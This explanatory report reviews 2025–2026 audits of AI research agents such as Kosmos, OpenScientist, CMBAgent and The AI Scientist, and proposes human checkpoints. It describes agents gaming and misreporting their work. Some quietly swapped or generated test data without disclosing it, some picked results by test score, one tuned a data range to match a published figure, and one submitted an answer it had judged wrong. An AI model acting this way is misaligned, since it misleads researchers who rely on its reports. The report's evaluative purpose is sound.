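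Kosmos checked the groups, transformed the data to stabilise their variance and compared the molecules one by one. The biggest changes were in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Cells can make nucleotides from scratch or recycle used parts, which takes less energy. The cooled brains had fewer used parts and more finished nucleotides, as we would expect if the cells were recycling more.

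The original researchers had reached the same conclusion. Nine of Kosmos's top fifteen molecules were also in their top fifteen. The two analyses gave nearly identical estimates of how much the top molecules had changed, with an R² of 0.998, where 1 means perfect agreement.

Kosmos then tried to rule out that the brains were also making more nucleotides from scratch. It looked for correlations between the nucleotides and the raw materials for new synthesis, found no strong ones, and concluded that recycling was the more likely explanation. The data cannot settle this because they are steady-state levels, which record only how much of each molecule was present at one moment. The same level can result from slow production and slow use, or from fast production and fast use. Telling the two apart requires following molecules through the pathway over time. The lack of strong correlations is also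 weak evidence in such a small experiment.

Mitchener and colleagues point out the flaw and say the conclusion is not definitive. The code was correct, so no program would have caught the problem. It took someone who knew what the instrument measures. A laboratory that missed it might skip the flow experiment and spend months of lab work on an unestablished mechanism.

An expert rejected another interpretation of the same data. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane lipids in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm ones. Kosmos presented the difference as an adaptation that could protect cell membranes in the cold. The expert doubted that such a small difference meant anything and noted that the controls, at 30.6%, lay between the two groups.

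The same split appeared in a project on heart muscle scarring, where Kosmos used inherited genetic variants to look for blood proteins that might cause or prevent it. Of the 32 proteins Kosmos listed, 31 were also on a list that people had produced by hand, and the effect sizes were almost the same. Kosmos then proposed that one variant acts by disrupting a binding site for a regulatory molecule, but current databases contain no predicted site at that position.

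Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos confuses statistical significance with scientific importance. This can also make it too strict. In a study of nerve-cell networks from five species, it rejected the idea that the networks' distributions shared a shape because a statistical test detected differences, although the curves visibly fell on top of one another.

Some of Kosmos's interpretations held up. It found that the current from a type of solar cell falls steadily as solvent vapour increases during manufacture. Nobody had reported this before, and the researchers later confirmed it. Kosmos also proposed a reason why certain neurons are vulnerable in ageing, and the underlying pattern of gene activity appeared again in another group's data. Interpretations need checks like these, and in both cases people arranged them after the run.

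### Did a run do six months of work?

Edison claims that one Kosmos run does as much as a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher does in six months. The figure comes from a survey of seven scientists, according to the company's announcement, *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025). Each scientist supplied a research goal, received the output and estimated how long the same findings would have taken without AI. The average estimate for a run of 20 cycles was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49. With seven answers and that much spread, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about four to eight months.

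The larger problem is that the survey asked the scientists to estimate elapsed calendar time from the day the data arrived, with a separate question about staffing. A project can take six months on the calendar while its researchers also teach and work on other things. And nobody timed a comparable team doing the same analysis.

Rodriques and Hinks call human estimates of saved time "intrinsically suspect" and offer two further arguments. One is a tally of the hours a person would need for the same work. Reading 1,500 papers at 15 minutes each would take 375 hours, and running 166 analyses at two hours each would take 332 hours, for a total of 4.1 months of full-time work. But this tally measures activity, and an experienced scientist would not read 1,500 papers in full to answer one question. By the paper's figures, only about 24 to 36 of the roughly 200 agent runs contributed to the discoveries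 in the final reports.

The better argument is that three of the discoveries repeated earlier human work that had taken about four months each. But people had chosen datasets they knew contained something to find, and had prepared them before Kosmos started. Rodriques and Hinks also concede that the human researchers may not have worked on those projects full time.

None of these estimates subtracts the time spent checking. At two hours per analysis, an expert would need about 50 to 70 hours, or less than two working weeks, to redo every analysis behind the reported discoveries. A laboratory that skipped this check would save only that time and leave the errors in its results. If a run really replaces four months of work, a thorough check would still leave most of the time saved.

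Rodriques and Hinks use the six-month figure to argue that METR's time horizons are too simple, but the two measures are hard to compare. METR's tasks have a known standard of success, while survey respondents estimated how long some findings would have taken, whether or not all of them were right. Completing a few hundred short tasks in parallel is also different from completing one task that takes a person six months.

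Longer runs may not be better either. The surveyed scientists counted more valuable findings as runs went from 5 to 20 cycles, but Rodriques and Hinks warn that a longer run is more likely to go down a "rabbit hole" after spurious correlations, and expect the benefit to reverse eventually. In a 35-cycle project on Alzheimer's disease, the team found the discoveries from cycle 8 more coherent, and rewrote those discoveries' titles and summaries by hand before generating the final report.

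### An audit with random genes

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, audited three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced from public data on radiation and cancer. They rebuilt each analysis and tested whether randomly chosen genes would do as well. The comparison with random genes shows whether a correctly computed pattern is unusual, which recalculation alone cannot show.

The hypothesis that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation failed. Across only four cell lines, the correlation was weak and in the opposite direction, and 76% of random gene sets gave one at least as strong. A second hypothesis was that a set of twelve genes could predict the return of prostate cancer. The set ranked patients by risk better than 98% of random sets did, but 37% of random sets separated high-risk from low-risk patients at least as sharply. Nusrat and Nusrat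 called this result uncertain.

The third hypothesis was that two genes predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. One did no better than chance. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 with the response, which only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count it as a well-supported discovery, which may be generous. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes for a strong correlation, CDO1 was bound to look exceptional beside a random gene. The audit also used the same data as Kosmos, so a test in new cell lines would be more convincing.

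Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show why the share of reproducible statements overstates how much a laboratory can build on. Each hypothesis came with a plausible biological explanation, yet only one gene clearly stood out from randomly chosen genes.

### OpenScientist

OpenScientist is a similar system whose code anyone can inspect and change. It uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, works through ten cycles by default and typically costs less than $10 a run. Its developers, four of whom had also co-authored the Kosmos paper, tested it on four medical projects (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026, *OpenScientist*). The evaluation was therefore not independent, but the developers were unusually frank about what went wrong.

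In one project, OpenScientist followed the analysis plan in a grant application to find which blood test best predicts amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. After ten runs, it picked the same test as a separate human analysis of the data. In early runs, it read blank cells as zeros, so people with no brain scan counted as having no amyloid. It also treated duplicate records as different people and used a threshold from the literature instead of the one the study had specified. The team fixed these problems with clearer instructions and cleaner data.

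Roberts and colleagues checked every script against the reported results and found complete agreement. This check is useful, but it would miss a script that reads blanks as zeros, because the script's output would still match the reported results. The team needed to know what a blank meant in this dataset, and the agent could not learn that from the file alone. A sensible point for a human check is right after the data is loaded, when a person can compare the number of participants and missing values with the study's records in a few minutes.

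OpenScientist also computed more reliably than it interpreted. In a study of brain cells, its estimates of gene activity had a correlation of 0.98 with an expert's own estimates. But it included a gene in its explanation of the disease process because the drop in the gene's activity was statistically significant, even though the drop was only about 1%.

In the most revealing test, OpenScientist derived four hypotheses from one dataset on a form of blood cancer, then tested them on two others. In one of these, the team had secretly shuffled the labels for disease stage, so that no real relationship between genes and stage remained. OpenScientist found support for three hypotheses in the real data, where it found 6,653 differences in gene activity, compared with 582 in the shuffled data. It noticed that the signal in the shuffled data was much weaker, but it didn't suspect the labels. Instead,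 it recommended processing the data differently to "recover biological signal", which can lead researchers to mistake noise for a result.

The paper is inconsistent about the results on shuffled data. Roberts and colleagues report in the results section that the three hypotheses had no support, but write in the discussion that some hypotheses remained statistically supported after randomisation. They also admit that OpenScientist does not correct for the number of tests it runs across cycles.

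OpenScientist rejected the fourth hypothesis because the first stage of the disease involved more genetic changes than the next. Roberts and colleagues call this a genuine biological insight and note that both datasets gave the same order. But the stages in the shuffled data were meaningless, so if the order appears there too, group sizes or some other artefact may be producing it. Human experts can also misread a correct calculation, so a checkpoint works better when the reviewer has a specific question to ask, such as whether the result would still appear if the labels were shuffled.

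### Has accuracy improved since 2025?

For Kosmos, this remains unclear. The test of 102 statements appears to have no published follow-up, and the product has changed. Edison Scientific now describes Kosmos as a system that scientists talk to and that starts further agents on request, which lets scientists intervene in a way the first version did not. Companies are also adopting it. Edison Scientific's *A library of discovery* lists a partnership with the drug company Incyte from May 2026.

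Newer benchmarks measure related abilities. Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* tracks how models perform on computational biology tasks the size of a research study, with results updated in October 2026. *HeurekaBench*, a 2026 benchmark for agents that analyse single-cell data, found that adding a component that criticises answers improved badly formed answers by up to 22% for agents built on open models. A higher score on either benchmark would be encouraging, but neither measures what share of the interpretations in a finished report are sound.

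Repeating the original test would answer that only with a larger sample. If a new version got 15 of 19 interpretations right instead of 11, chance could easily explain the difference. To detect an improvement from 58% to 79% reliably, Edison or an outside group would need to judge roughly 75 interpretations from each version.

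## Silent errors in cosmology and materials simulations

A simulation uses known physical laws to compute what should happen. For many problems the right answer is already known, so researchers can give an agent the same problem and check its result. Several groups did this in 2026 and often found that the agent's code ran normally but produced wrong numbers.

### Fourteen calculations with known answers

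In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source agent system for cosmology. They first used its one-shot setting, in which the agent writes and runs code without a separate planning or review stage. All 14 tasks involved CAMB, a standard program for predicting the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. A task specifies properties of a universe, such as its expansion rate and amount of dark matter, and typically asks for a curve of the radiation's strength at each angular scale. The agent has to pass the right numbers to CAMB, process the output and save the curve.

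Rawat and Flek first checked whether the agent had saved a file of the right shape. They then scored the parameters in its code and how closely its curve matched a reference solution, each from 0 to 1. The final score is the product of the two, or zero if there is no valid file. They ran every task ten times on each of three systems, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| System | Valid file | Parameter accuracy | Final score |
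|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, one answer | 9% | – | about 0 |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 62% | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with the documentation | 96% | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Documentation raised the agent's score from 0.15 to 0.85, which is the sixfold improvement reported in the paper's abstract. The abstract gives the figures as "0.85 vs. ≈ 0", but the score of about 0 is for the model alone.

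The agent without documentation is the most dangerous of the three. The model alone produced no valid file in 91% of trials, so its failures were usually visible. In about 47% of its trials, the agent without documentation produced a valid file and set the parameters acceptably but got the curve wrong. That is roughly three-quarters of the trials in which it produced a valid file. The true share may be higher, because a curve counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for accuracy.

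### One missing setting

With documentation, the agent scored close to 1 on most tasks but almost always failed two. One of these, on which it scored 0.09, concerned B-modes, a swirling pattern in the radiation's polarisation. Both gravitational waves from the early universe and the bending of light by matter along its path can produce this pattern.

The agent's code was valid and CAMB ran. The mistake was in a convention. Cosmologists label angular scales with a number ℓ, which is larger for smaller patches of sky, and write the strength at each scale either as a raw value *C*_ℓ or in a rescaled form that is easier to read on a graph:

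*D*_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ + 1) *C*_ℓ / 2π

CAMB returns the rescaled form unless the code sets `raw_cl=True`. The task needed raw values, but in most trials the agent left this setting out. The two forms are nearly equal at ℓ = 2, but at ℓ = 1,000 the rescaled value is about 160,000 times larger. Rawat and Flek put the resulting error at a factor of about 100,000. The saved file looked normal, and the agent gave no warning.

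A unit check would have missed this because ℓ has no units, so both forms have the same units. Comparing the output with a known reference value would have caught it. The first peak of the temperature curve, near ℓ = 220, is about 5,700 square microkelvins high in the rescaled form and about 0.7 in the raw form, so printing the peak height shows which convention the code uses.

The agent also left out the contribution from gravitational waves in every trial. Testing a limiting case exposes this error. If setting the gravitational waves to zero and rerunning the code doesn't change the curve, the code never included them.

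In the other failed task, the agent correctly calculated how much of the distortion from bent light could be removed at each angular scale, but then averaged the results into a single number. The agent scored 0.02. A plot would have shown a flat line instead of a curve. The documentation did not specify the conventions for either task, so it could not have prevented these mistakes.

### A galaxy with too much dark matter

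Rawat and Flek then designed four research problems to stress-test CMBAgent in its multi-step setting, where it plans the work, assigns steps to specialised agents, reviews the results and retries failed steps. In two of the problems, the data cannot firmly determine everything the prompt asks for. The other two require the agent to stay consistent through a long analysis. Rawat and Flek ran each problem five times and scored the runs against published values.

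One problem was to estimate the dark matter around the spiral galaxy NGC 3198. Its outer gas orbits faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain, and astronomers attribute the difference to a halo of dark matter. The agent received orbital speeds at various distances from the centre and fitted a standard halo model to them. The model has two unknowns, the halo's total mass and its concentration, which is how tightly the mass is packed towards the centre. The published values are about 0.9 trillion solar masses and a concentration of 6.8, give or take 2.

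One run returned a mass of 7.9 trillion solar masses and a concentration of 1.2, which Rawat and Flek call physically impossible. The agent reported an uncertainty of about 15% on the mass and did not flag a problem. Its plot of the fit looked acceptable.

The plot could look acceptable because the measurements stop about 44 kiloparsecs (140,000 light years) from the centre, where the standard formula gives orbital speeds of roughly 150 km/s for both the published halo and the agent's halo. At 200 kiloparsecs, the published halo gives about 140 km/s and the agent's about 250, far above any speed measured in this galaxy. Extending the model beyond the data would therefore have exposed the problem, as would comparing the agent's halo with that of the Milky Way, which rotates faster than NGC 3198 but has a halo of only about one trillion solar masses.

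All five runs missed the published mass, with answers from 10 billion to 8 trillion solar masses. Rawat and Flek blame a known trade-off, in which a heavier, looser halo fits nearly as well as a lighter, denser one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the trade-off alone should give every run the same wide range of possible masses, not a precise answer that changes by a factor of up to 800 between runs. The runs must also have differed in something else, such as a formula, an assumption or a search that stopped too early. Repeating the analysis would have revealed that something was wrong here, even to someone who didn't know the right mass.

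The supernova problem is a less clear failure. The agent estimated the share of dark energy at 0.722, compared with the published 0.720. It also reported the universe's expansion rate as 69.99 ± 0.34, which these data cannot determine without an independent measure of distance. If every supernova were 5% further away, an expansion rate about 5% lower would fit equally well. Rawat and Flek call the agent's decision to estimate the rate unauthorised, but their own prompt asked for it. They also argue that the result only reflects the range the agent allowed, 50 to 90, but an estimate limited only by that range would be far less precise. More likely, the agent recovered the value of 70 that the data's compilers had assumed when they converted brightness into distance. It still should have warned that this was not a measurement.

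In a third problem, one run gave the mass at which planets change from Neptune-like to Jupiter-like as a logarithm, 4.94. Rawat and Flek count this as a failure because the scale was inconsistent. As a natural logarithm, 4.94 means 140 Earth masses, close to the published 127, but in base ten it means 87,000 Earth masses, or about 270 Jupiters. The calculation may well have been right, but someone who assumed base ten would have used a far too large mass in later work.

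In the last problem, on galaxies that bend light, only one run in five produced usable output. Across all four problems, the agent never warned about the known weaknesses of its results.

### Reproducing published materials simulations

Reproducing a published simulation is harder than the CAMB tasks, which came with a method, because papers often leave out settings that specialists take for granted. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this with AutoMat, a benchmark of 85 claims from ten papers. An agent receives a claim, the paper and sometimes the original code or data, and has up to 72 hours on a computing cluster. A language model then scores the attempt from 1 to 5 using an expert's procedure, and 4 or 5 counts as success. Experts also scored 40 of the runs and passed 15, while the model passed 13,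 so the model's scoring was slightly strict.

The best system, Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 53% of the claims, while OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded on 23%. When agents had to reconstruct the method from the paper alone, every system except the best had a success rate near zero. With the original code or data, success rates were between 37% and 71%. When agents received finished simulation outputs and mainly had to interpret them, they succeeded only 36% to 45% of the time, so interpreting results was difficult too, as it was for Kosmos.

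The most common problem was an unfinished procedure, which affected 47% of the best system's runs. In 19% the agent departed from the required method, and in 14% the software or computing resources failed. Some runs had several problems. The scoring model's labels agreed only moderately with the experts' labels.

Many of these failures are easy to see. In one run, an agent noticed that files it needed were missing and gave up in under nine minutes. The run wasted little time, and nobody would mistake it for a result.

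A run that Huang and colleagues counted as a success is more troubling. The claim being tested was that a model for predicting the structure of alloys is about 89% accurate between 1,250 and 1,450 kelvin. The agent loaded the right model but guessed wrong about which column of the data held the temperature. It then tried several ranges of values in that column and kept the one whose accuracy, 88.94%, came closest to the published figure. The result therefore did not test the claim about temperature.

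Converting the chosen column back into kelvin and comparing it with the known temperatures would have exposed the mistake. A better precaution is to withhold the published accuracy until the agent has settled on its method, because a reference value is useful as a check only if the agent cannot adjust its work to match it.

### Evidence that agents collect and ignore

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined agents' execution logs to find out why an agent would continue past a visible sign of trouble. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas, including molecular simulation and chemical analysis. A language model labelled each hypothesis, test and piece of evidence in 626 of the logs and recorded how they were connected. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels they checked.

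In 68% of the logs, the agent collected some evidence that it never used. A single unused observation is enough for a log to count toward this figure. In 26% of all logs, the agent revised a hypothesis that evidence had contradicted. The other 74% may include runs that never produced a contradiction, so they can't all be counted as cases where the agent ignored one.

The results by model suggest that the first measure partly reflects how much evidence an agent collects:

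| Model | Left some evidence unused | Revised after a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35% | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best on the tasks, made the most tool calls and revised its hypotheses most often. The extra calls gave it more observations to leave unused. Agents left evidence unused most often in tasks with a set procedure (82% of logs), yet the best agents scored nearly perfectly on such tasks when the instructions were detailed. Ignoring an observation is harmless if the procedure is right and nothing unexpected happens.

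Some individual logs are more worrying than the averages. While trying to identify a molecule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the spectrum of its candidate and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. It wrote that the candidate must be wrong, then submitted it anyway and attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation. In a molecular simulation, GPT-4o received the message that all eight atoms had been lost. It blamed the heating rate and never revisited its earlier confusion about where the file describing the forces between atoms was stored.

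*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested more directly whether answers depend on evidence, by removing the evidence behind the correct answers from existing test questions. Claude agents noticed the change but often kept their original answers, for which the benchmark still awarded 77% of its credit. Reversing the evidence often didn't change the answer either.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes one remedy, which is to make agents link every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. A reviewer then has much less to check, though an agent can still misread the evidence it cites.

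### Tests with newer models

The models in these three main studies are now old, especially GPT-4o-mini, so the 47% rate of silent errors should not be taken as current. No one appears to have published a repeat of the cosmology tests with a stronger model. The closest substitute is *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 94 tasks from 15 materials studies. The researchers had run the heavy simulations in advance, so agents only had to prepare the inputs, analyse the outputs or run light calculations. With full instructions, the models passed between 63% and 98% of the tasks.

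This is good evidence that agents can handle well-specified simulation work. Current models also did well on longer workflows, in which the agent ran every simulation itself. Seven of the nine models (GPT-6.2 Astra was not one of them) attempted eight workflows three times, with and without detailed guidance on the method. The table shows results for four of the seven.

| Model | Full guidance | Reduced guidance |
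|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

The high scores are not directly comparable with AutoMat's 53% because Zhang and colleagues chose different claims, stated the methods more fully and used fixed scoring rules. They also point out that at least 31 of AutoMat's 85 claims come from one paper, so that paper strongly affects the result.

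Silent errors remained, and preparing inputs was the weakest stage. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 77% of the input-preparation tasks and about 97% of the others. Zhang and colleagues found 18 software usage errors across three models, all in input-preparation tasks, where the agent could not run the software and so received no error message.

Some mistakes produce no error message. Two atom-thin layers of material stick together partly through van der Waals forces, weak attractions that many simulations omit by default. Four agents built on three different models all left these forces out, so a vote among them would not have caught the mistake. Without these forces, a simulation usually puts the layers too far apart, so comparing the result with a measured spacing can reveal the problem.

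In a workflow on the magnetism of chromium nitride, the agents' own output contained warning signs in most of the failed runs. One step describes the electrons as compact clouds and prints their spread, which was 25 to 28 square ångströms in successful runs. Nine of the 15 failed runs either had spreads of 105 to 215 or included a calculation that did not converge. The agents continued anyway, and some of the magnetic couplings they computed were wrong by as much as 116%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that specialists learn to spot such anomalies through practice and rarely write down how. Once a specialist writes down a rule, a program can apply it and stop any run with a spread above, say, 50.

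### Delegating a simulation

These results support letting an agent run and analyse a simulation when a person has specified the method and a program can test the output, but not letting an agent choose the method and then accepting its answer just because the code finished running. Good documentation makes a large difference, but it needs to cover conventions and warning signs as well as the software's commands.

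The best time for a human check is after the agent prepares the inputs and before the main simulation starts. Agents make the most mistakes in the inputs, and a specialist can review a page of settings in far less time than a cluster needs to repeat the simulation. A single AutoMat run could use 96 processor cores for 72 hours, or about 6,900 core-hours.

Before that checkpoint, the agent should run the same code on a small problem whose known answer it has not seen. For CAMB, that could be the height of the first peak. The specialist should also choose a limiting case, such as removing the gravitational waves, and state in advance how the result should change. Together, these tests would have caught both errors in the B-mode task. The agent can rerun them automatically whenever it changes the code.

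Such tests matter more in new research than in these studies, where the researchers could find the errors because they already had the answers. A team simulating a new material has no published value to compare with. Huang and colleagues note that predictions of new materials now outpace the experiments that could confirm them, so simulations help decide which materials a laboratory tries to make. A silent error may lead a laboratory to spend months trying to make an unstable material, or keep anyone from trying to make a good one.

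## Complete machine-learning studies by The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory

In the simulation studies, people chose the problem and already knew the answer. The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with several universities, carries out a whole research project. A user names a subfield of machine learning, and the system thinks of an idea, runs the experiments and writes a conference paper. Agent Laboratory covers most of the same stages but starts from a researcher's idea. The researcher can give feedback at every stage or let the system finish alone.

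### From an idea to a paper

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which proposes ideas, searches the literature and discards any idea too close to published work. Its more autonomous version then explores many variants of an experiment in parallel. If a script crashes, or if a model that reads images flags problems in the plots, the system marks that variant as buggy and may try to repair it. It tries to improve on the other variants.

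The system runs its experiments in four stages: it gets a first version to work, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and removes components one at a time to see what each contributes. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising variant as the starting point for the next. The system then writes the paper from its notes and plots, and searches for references to cite. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15.

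To test the results, Yamada and colleagues submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. The team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

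The system wrote the papers without human edits, but people filtered its output at every stage. They also chose which papers to submit, partly by checking whether the code correctly implemented the idea. Yamada and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would have written the same three papers, plus others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but a laboratory that delegated the whole project would still have needed to find the good papers among the rest.

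Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the system often has naive ideas, implements the main idea incorrectly, makes errors in experiments and invents details, including inaccurate citations. They warn that such confident errors may persist and keep people from reliably trusting its output. Incorrect implementation is the hardest of these faults to notice, because the code can run without showing an error.

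### An invented puzzle

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah at Carnegie Mellon University independently audited both systems in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025). They looked for four faults: choosing convenient benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods), letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and reporting results selectively.

Luo and colleagues invented a new task because a language model may have read the published answers to a familiar one during training. Each example is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether a row is accepted or rejected. For instance, the rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system has to design and train a model to classify the rows.

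The data came in three parts, as in most machine-learning research. A model learns from the training set, researchers compare versions of it on the validation set, and they use the test set once, at the end, to measure how well the chosen version works on new data.

### Choosing benchmarks

Luo and colleagues offered the systems 20 versions of the puzzle, from very easy to very hard, and asked them to choose four. For each version's dataset, the systems saw only a random five-letter name and the best previous score, which was higher for easier versions. The order of the datasets changed with every run.

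In the 945 of 1,000 runs where Agent Laboratory made an explicit choice, it picked the first four datasets on the list 82% of the time. Someone choosing at random would do that once in 4,845 attempts on average. Without the previous scores, the share was still 80%.

The AI Scientist named its datasets in only about a third of 1,000 research ideas. When it could see the previous scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't. It evidently favored high scores, but this differs from the usual cherry-picking because the system chose before running any experiments, so it didn't know where its own method would do well, and a high previous score is harder to beat. Still, a method tested mostly on easy puzzles may fail on hard ones.

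### Leaked test data and swapped datasets

Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems trained on test data by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that has learned the rule perfectly then scores only 80% or 70%, because its predictions don't match the flipped labels. A score well above this ceiling suggests that the system used the test labels.

Luo and colleagues found no such peeking in 20 runs of each system. In a short talk on the audit, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) says that the systems do peek, but the paper's results do not support that.

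The systems sometimes changed the dataset. The AI Scientist exceeded the ceiling in five runs, scoring 80.3% once, 97.5% once and 100% three times. In these runs it had used only part of the data or generated its own, although the prompt included a script for loading the full dataset. The scores near 100% probably came from new data with no flipped labels, since a sample of the original data would still have contained some. Some of the finished papers did not mention the change.

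Agent Laboratory did this twice. In one run it used part of the data and scored 71% against a ceiling of 70%. The excess could easily be luck. If it tested on 1,000 rows, for example, even a perfect model's score would typically vary by about 1.5 points. In the other run it generated a dataset, according to its log for faster training or prototyping. It disclosed neither change in its papers.

Seven altered datasets in 40 runs is a high rate for an error that makes a paper's main number meaningless. The error is easy to prevent by having a separate program hold the official test set and score the final model. The agent can then experiment on any data, but it can't report a score from the wrong data.

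Agent Laboratory also failed in a more obvious way. In seven of its 20 runs, the models it produced scored between 49% and 54% on a task where guessing gives 50%, so they had learned almost nothing.

### Two metrics that disagree

The third test used two equally reasonable versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. Luo and colleagues explained both to the systems, then mislabelled some of the test data so that one score came out lower. With a simple baseline model, the two scores differed by 3 to 5 points, enough to tempt a researcher to report only the better one.

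Which metrics Agent Laboratory reported depended more on their order in the prompt than on the results. When the shape metric came first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten where that metric gave the worse result. When the colour metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape metric, which was higher in those runs, but three runs are too few to suggest a pattern.

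The AI Scientist reported both requested metrics in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 it reported neither and instead used measures such as its training loss or a metric of its own. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse in either system, but getting a different measure of quality from the one it asked for is a problem for a company whatever the reason. A program can check for this by looking for the requested metric in the results.

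### Choosing results by their test scores

The clearest fault was in how the systems select results. Both use a language model to judge finished experiments and choose which one to build on or report, and that model has access to the test scores.

To measure the effect, Luo and colleagues took 20 projects and picked five candidate experiments from each, with the same ranking on training, validation and test scores. They had each system's selection step choose one. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and repeated the selection. A selector that ignored test scores would have chosen the same way both times. The table shows how often each candidate was chosen in 200 trials.

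| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist, original | The AI Scientist, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist never chose the worst candidate in the original trials, but chose it about half the time once that candidate had the best test score. This choice is also worrying because a model that does badly on the data it learned from and very well on new data is so odd that a careful researcher would look for a bug before reporting it.

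Choosing a variant of a method by its test score inflates the reported result, even when every score is genuine. Suppose an agent tries five variants that would each get 70% of examples right in the long run. It tests each on 1,000 validation examples and 1,000 test examples, and the scores vary by chance.

| Variant | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70.2% | 69.1% |
| B | 69.5% | 71.8% |
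| C | 71.6% | 70.4% |
| D | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| E | 68.4% | 70.1% |

An agent that chooses by validation score picks C and reports its test score of 70.4%, while one that chooses by test score picks B and reports 71.8%. If the best earlier method also scored 70.4%, the second agent would report a false improvement of 1.4 points, because B would score only about 70% on fresh data.

The inflation grows with the number of attempts and shrinks as the test set gets larger. If the chance errors are independent, the best of five variants will score on average 1.7 points too high on 1,000 examples, and the best of 20 will score 2.7 points too high. On 200 examples, the best of 20 will score about 6 points too high. An agent that cuts the test set to save time therefore increases the inflation from selective reporting.

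With the 10,000 test examples in the audit, the best of five scores would be only about half a point too high. The experiment with reversed scores showed that the selectors favour high test scores, but it didn't measure how much this had inflated the results in any finished paper. Human researchers also pick their best results, but Luo and colleagues think the risk is greater with agents because they can try many variants quickly. The remedy is to hide the test scores from the system until it has made its final choice.

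### What a reviewer can detect

Someone reading the paper sees variant B's score and can't know about the other four. Luo and colleagues tested how much the execution log helps by building an automated auditor from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of the four faults, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code together.

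| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone barely helped the auditor. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the full logs and code for research done by agents. The large difference supports this, although the test was easier than a real audit. The team added leakage and metric misuse by hand, and changed the material to match, because these faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work. The auditor also received detailed rules for the particular fault it was looking for.

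An accuracy of 74% is too low for the auditor to decide alone. Given the logs and code, it caught 78% of the faults but wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If 10 of 100 studies had a given fault, it would flag about 35, of which only 8 would have the fault. If it checked every study for all four faults and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about three-quarters of sound studies at least once. The auditor could help an editor decide which logs to read first, but a person would still have to read them.

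### How the developers replied

Shah presented the audit at a research-integrity conference in Vancouver in May 2026, and press reports made its findings sound more dramatic. Library Learning Space (2026), reposting the start of an article in *Science*, lists "making up data" among the misbehaviours. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. The paper makes the narrower claim that the systems trained and tested real models, but sometimes on data they had generated themselves, and didn't always disclose it. It attributes this to a preference for quick solutions that score well and reports finding no intention to deceive, though the harm to a reader who trusts the result is the same.

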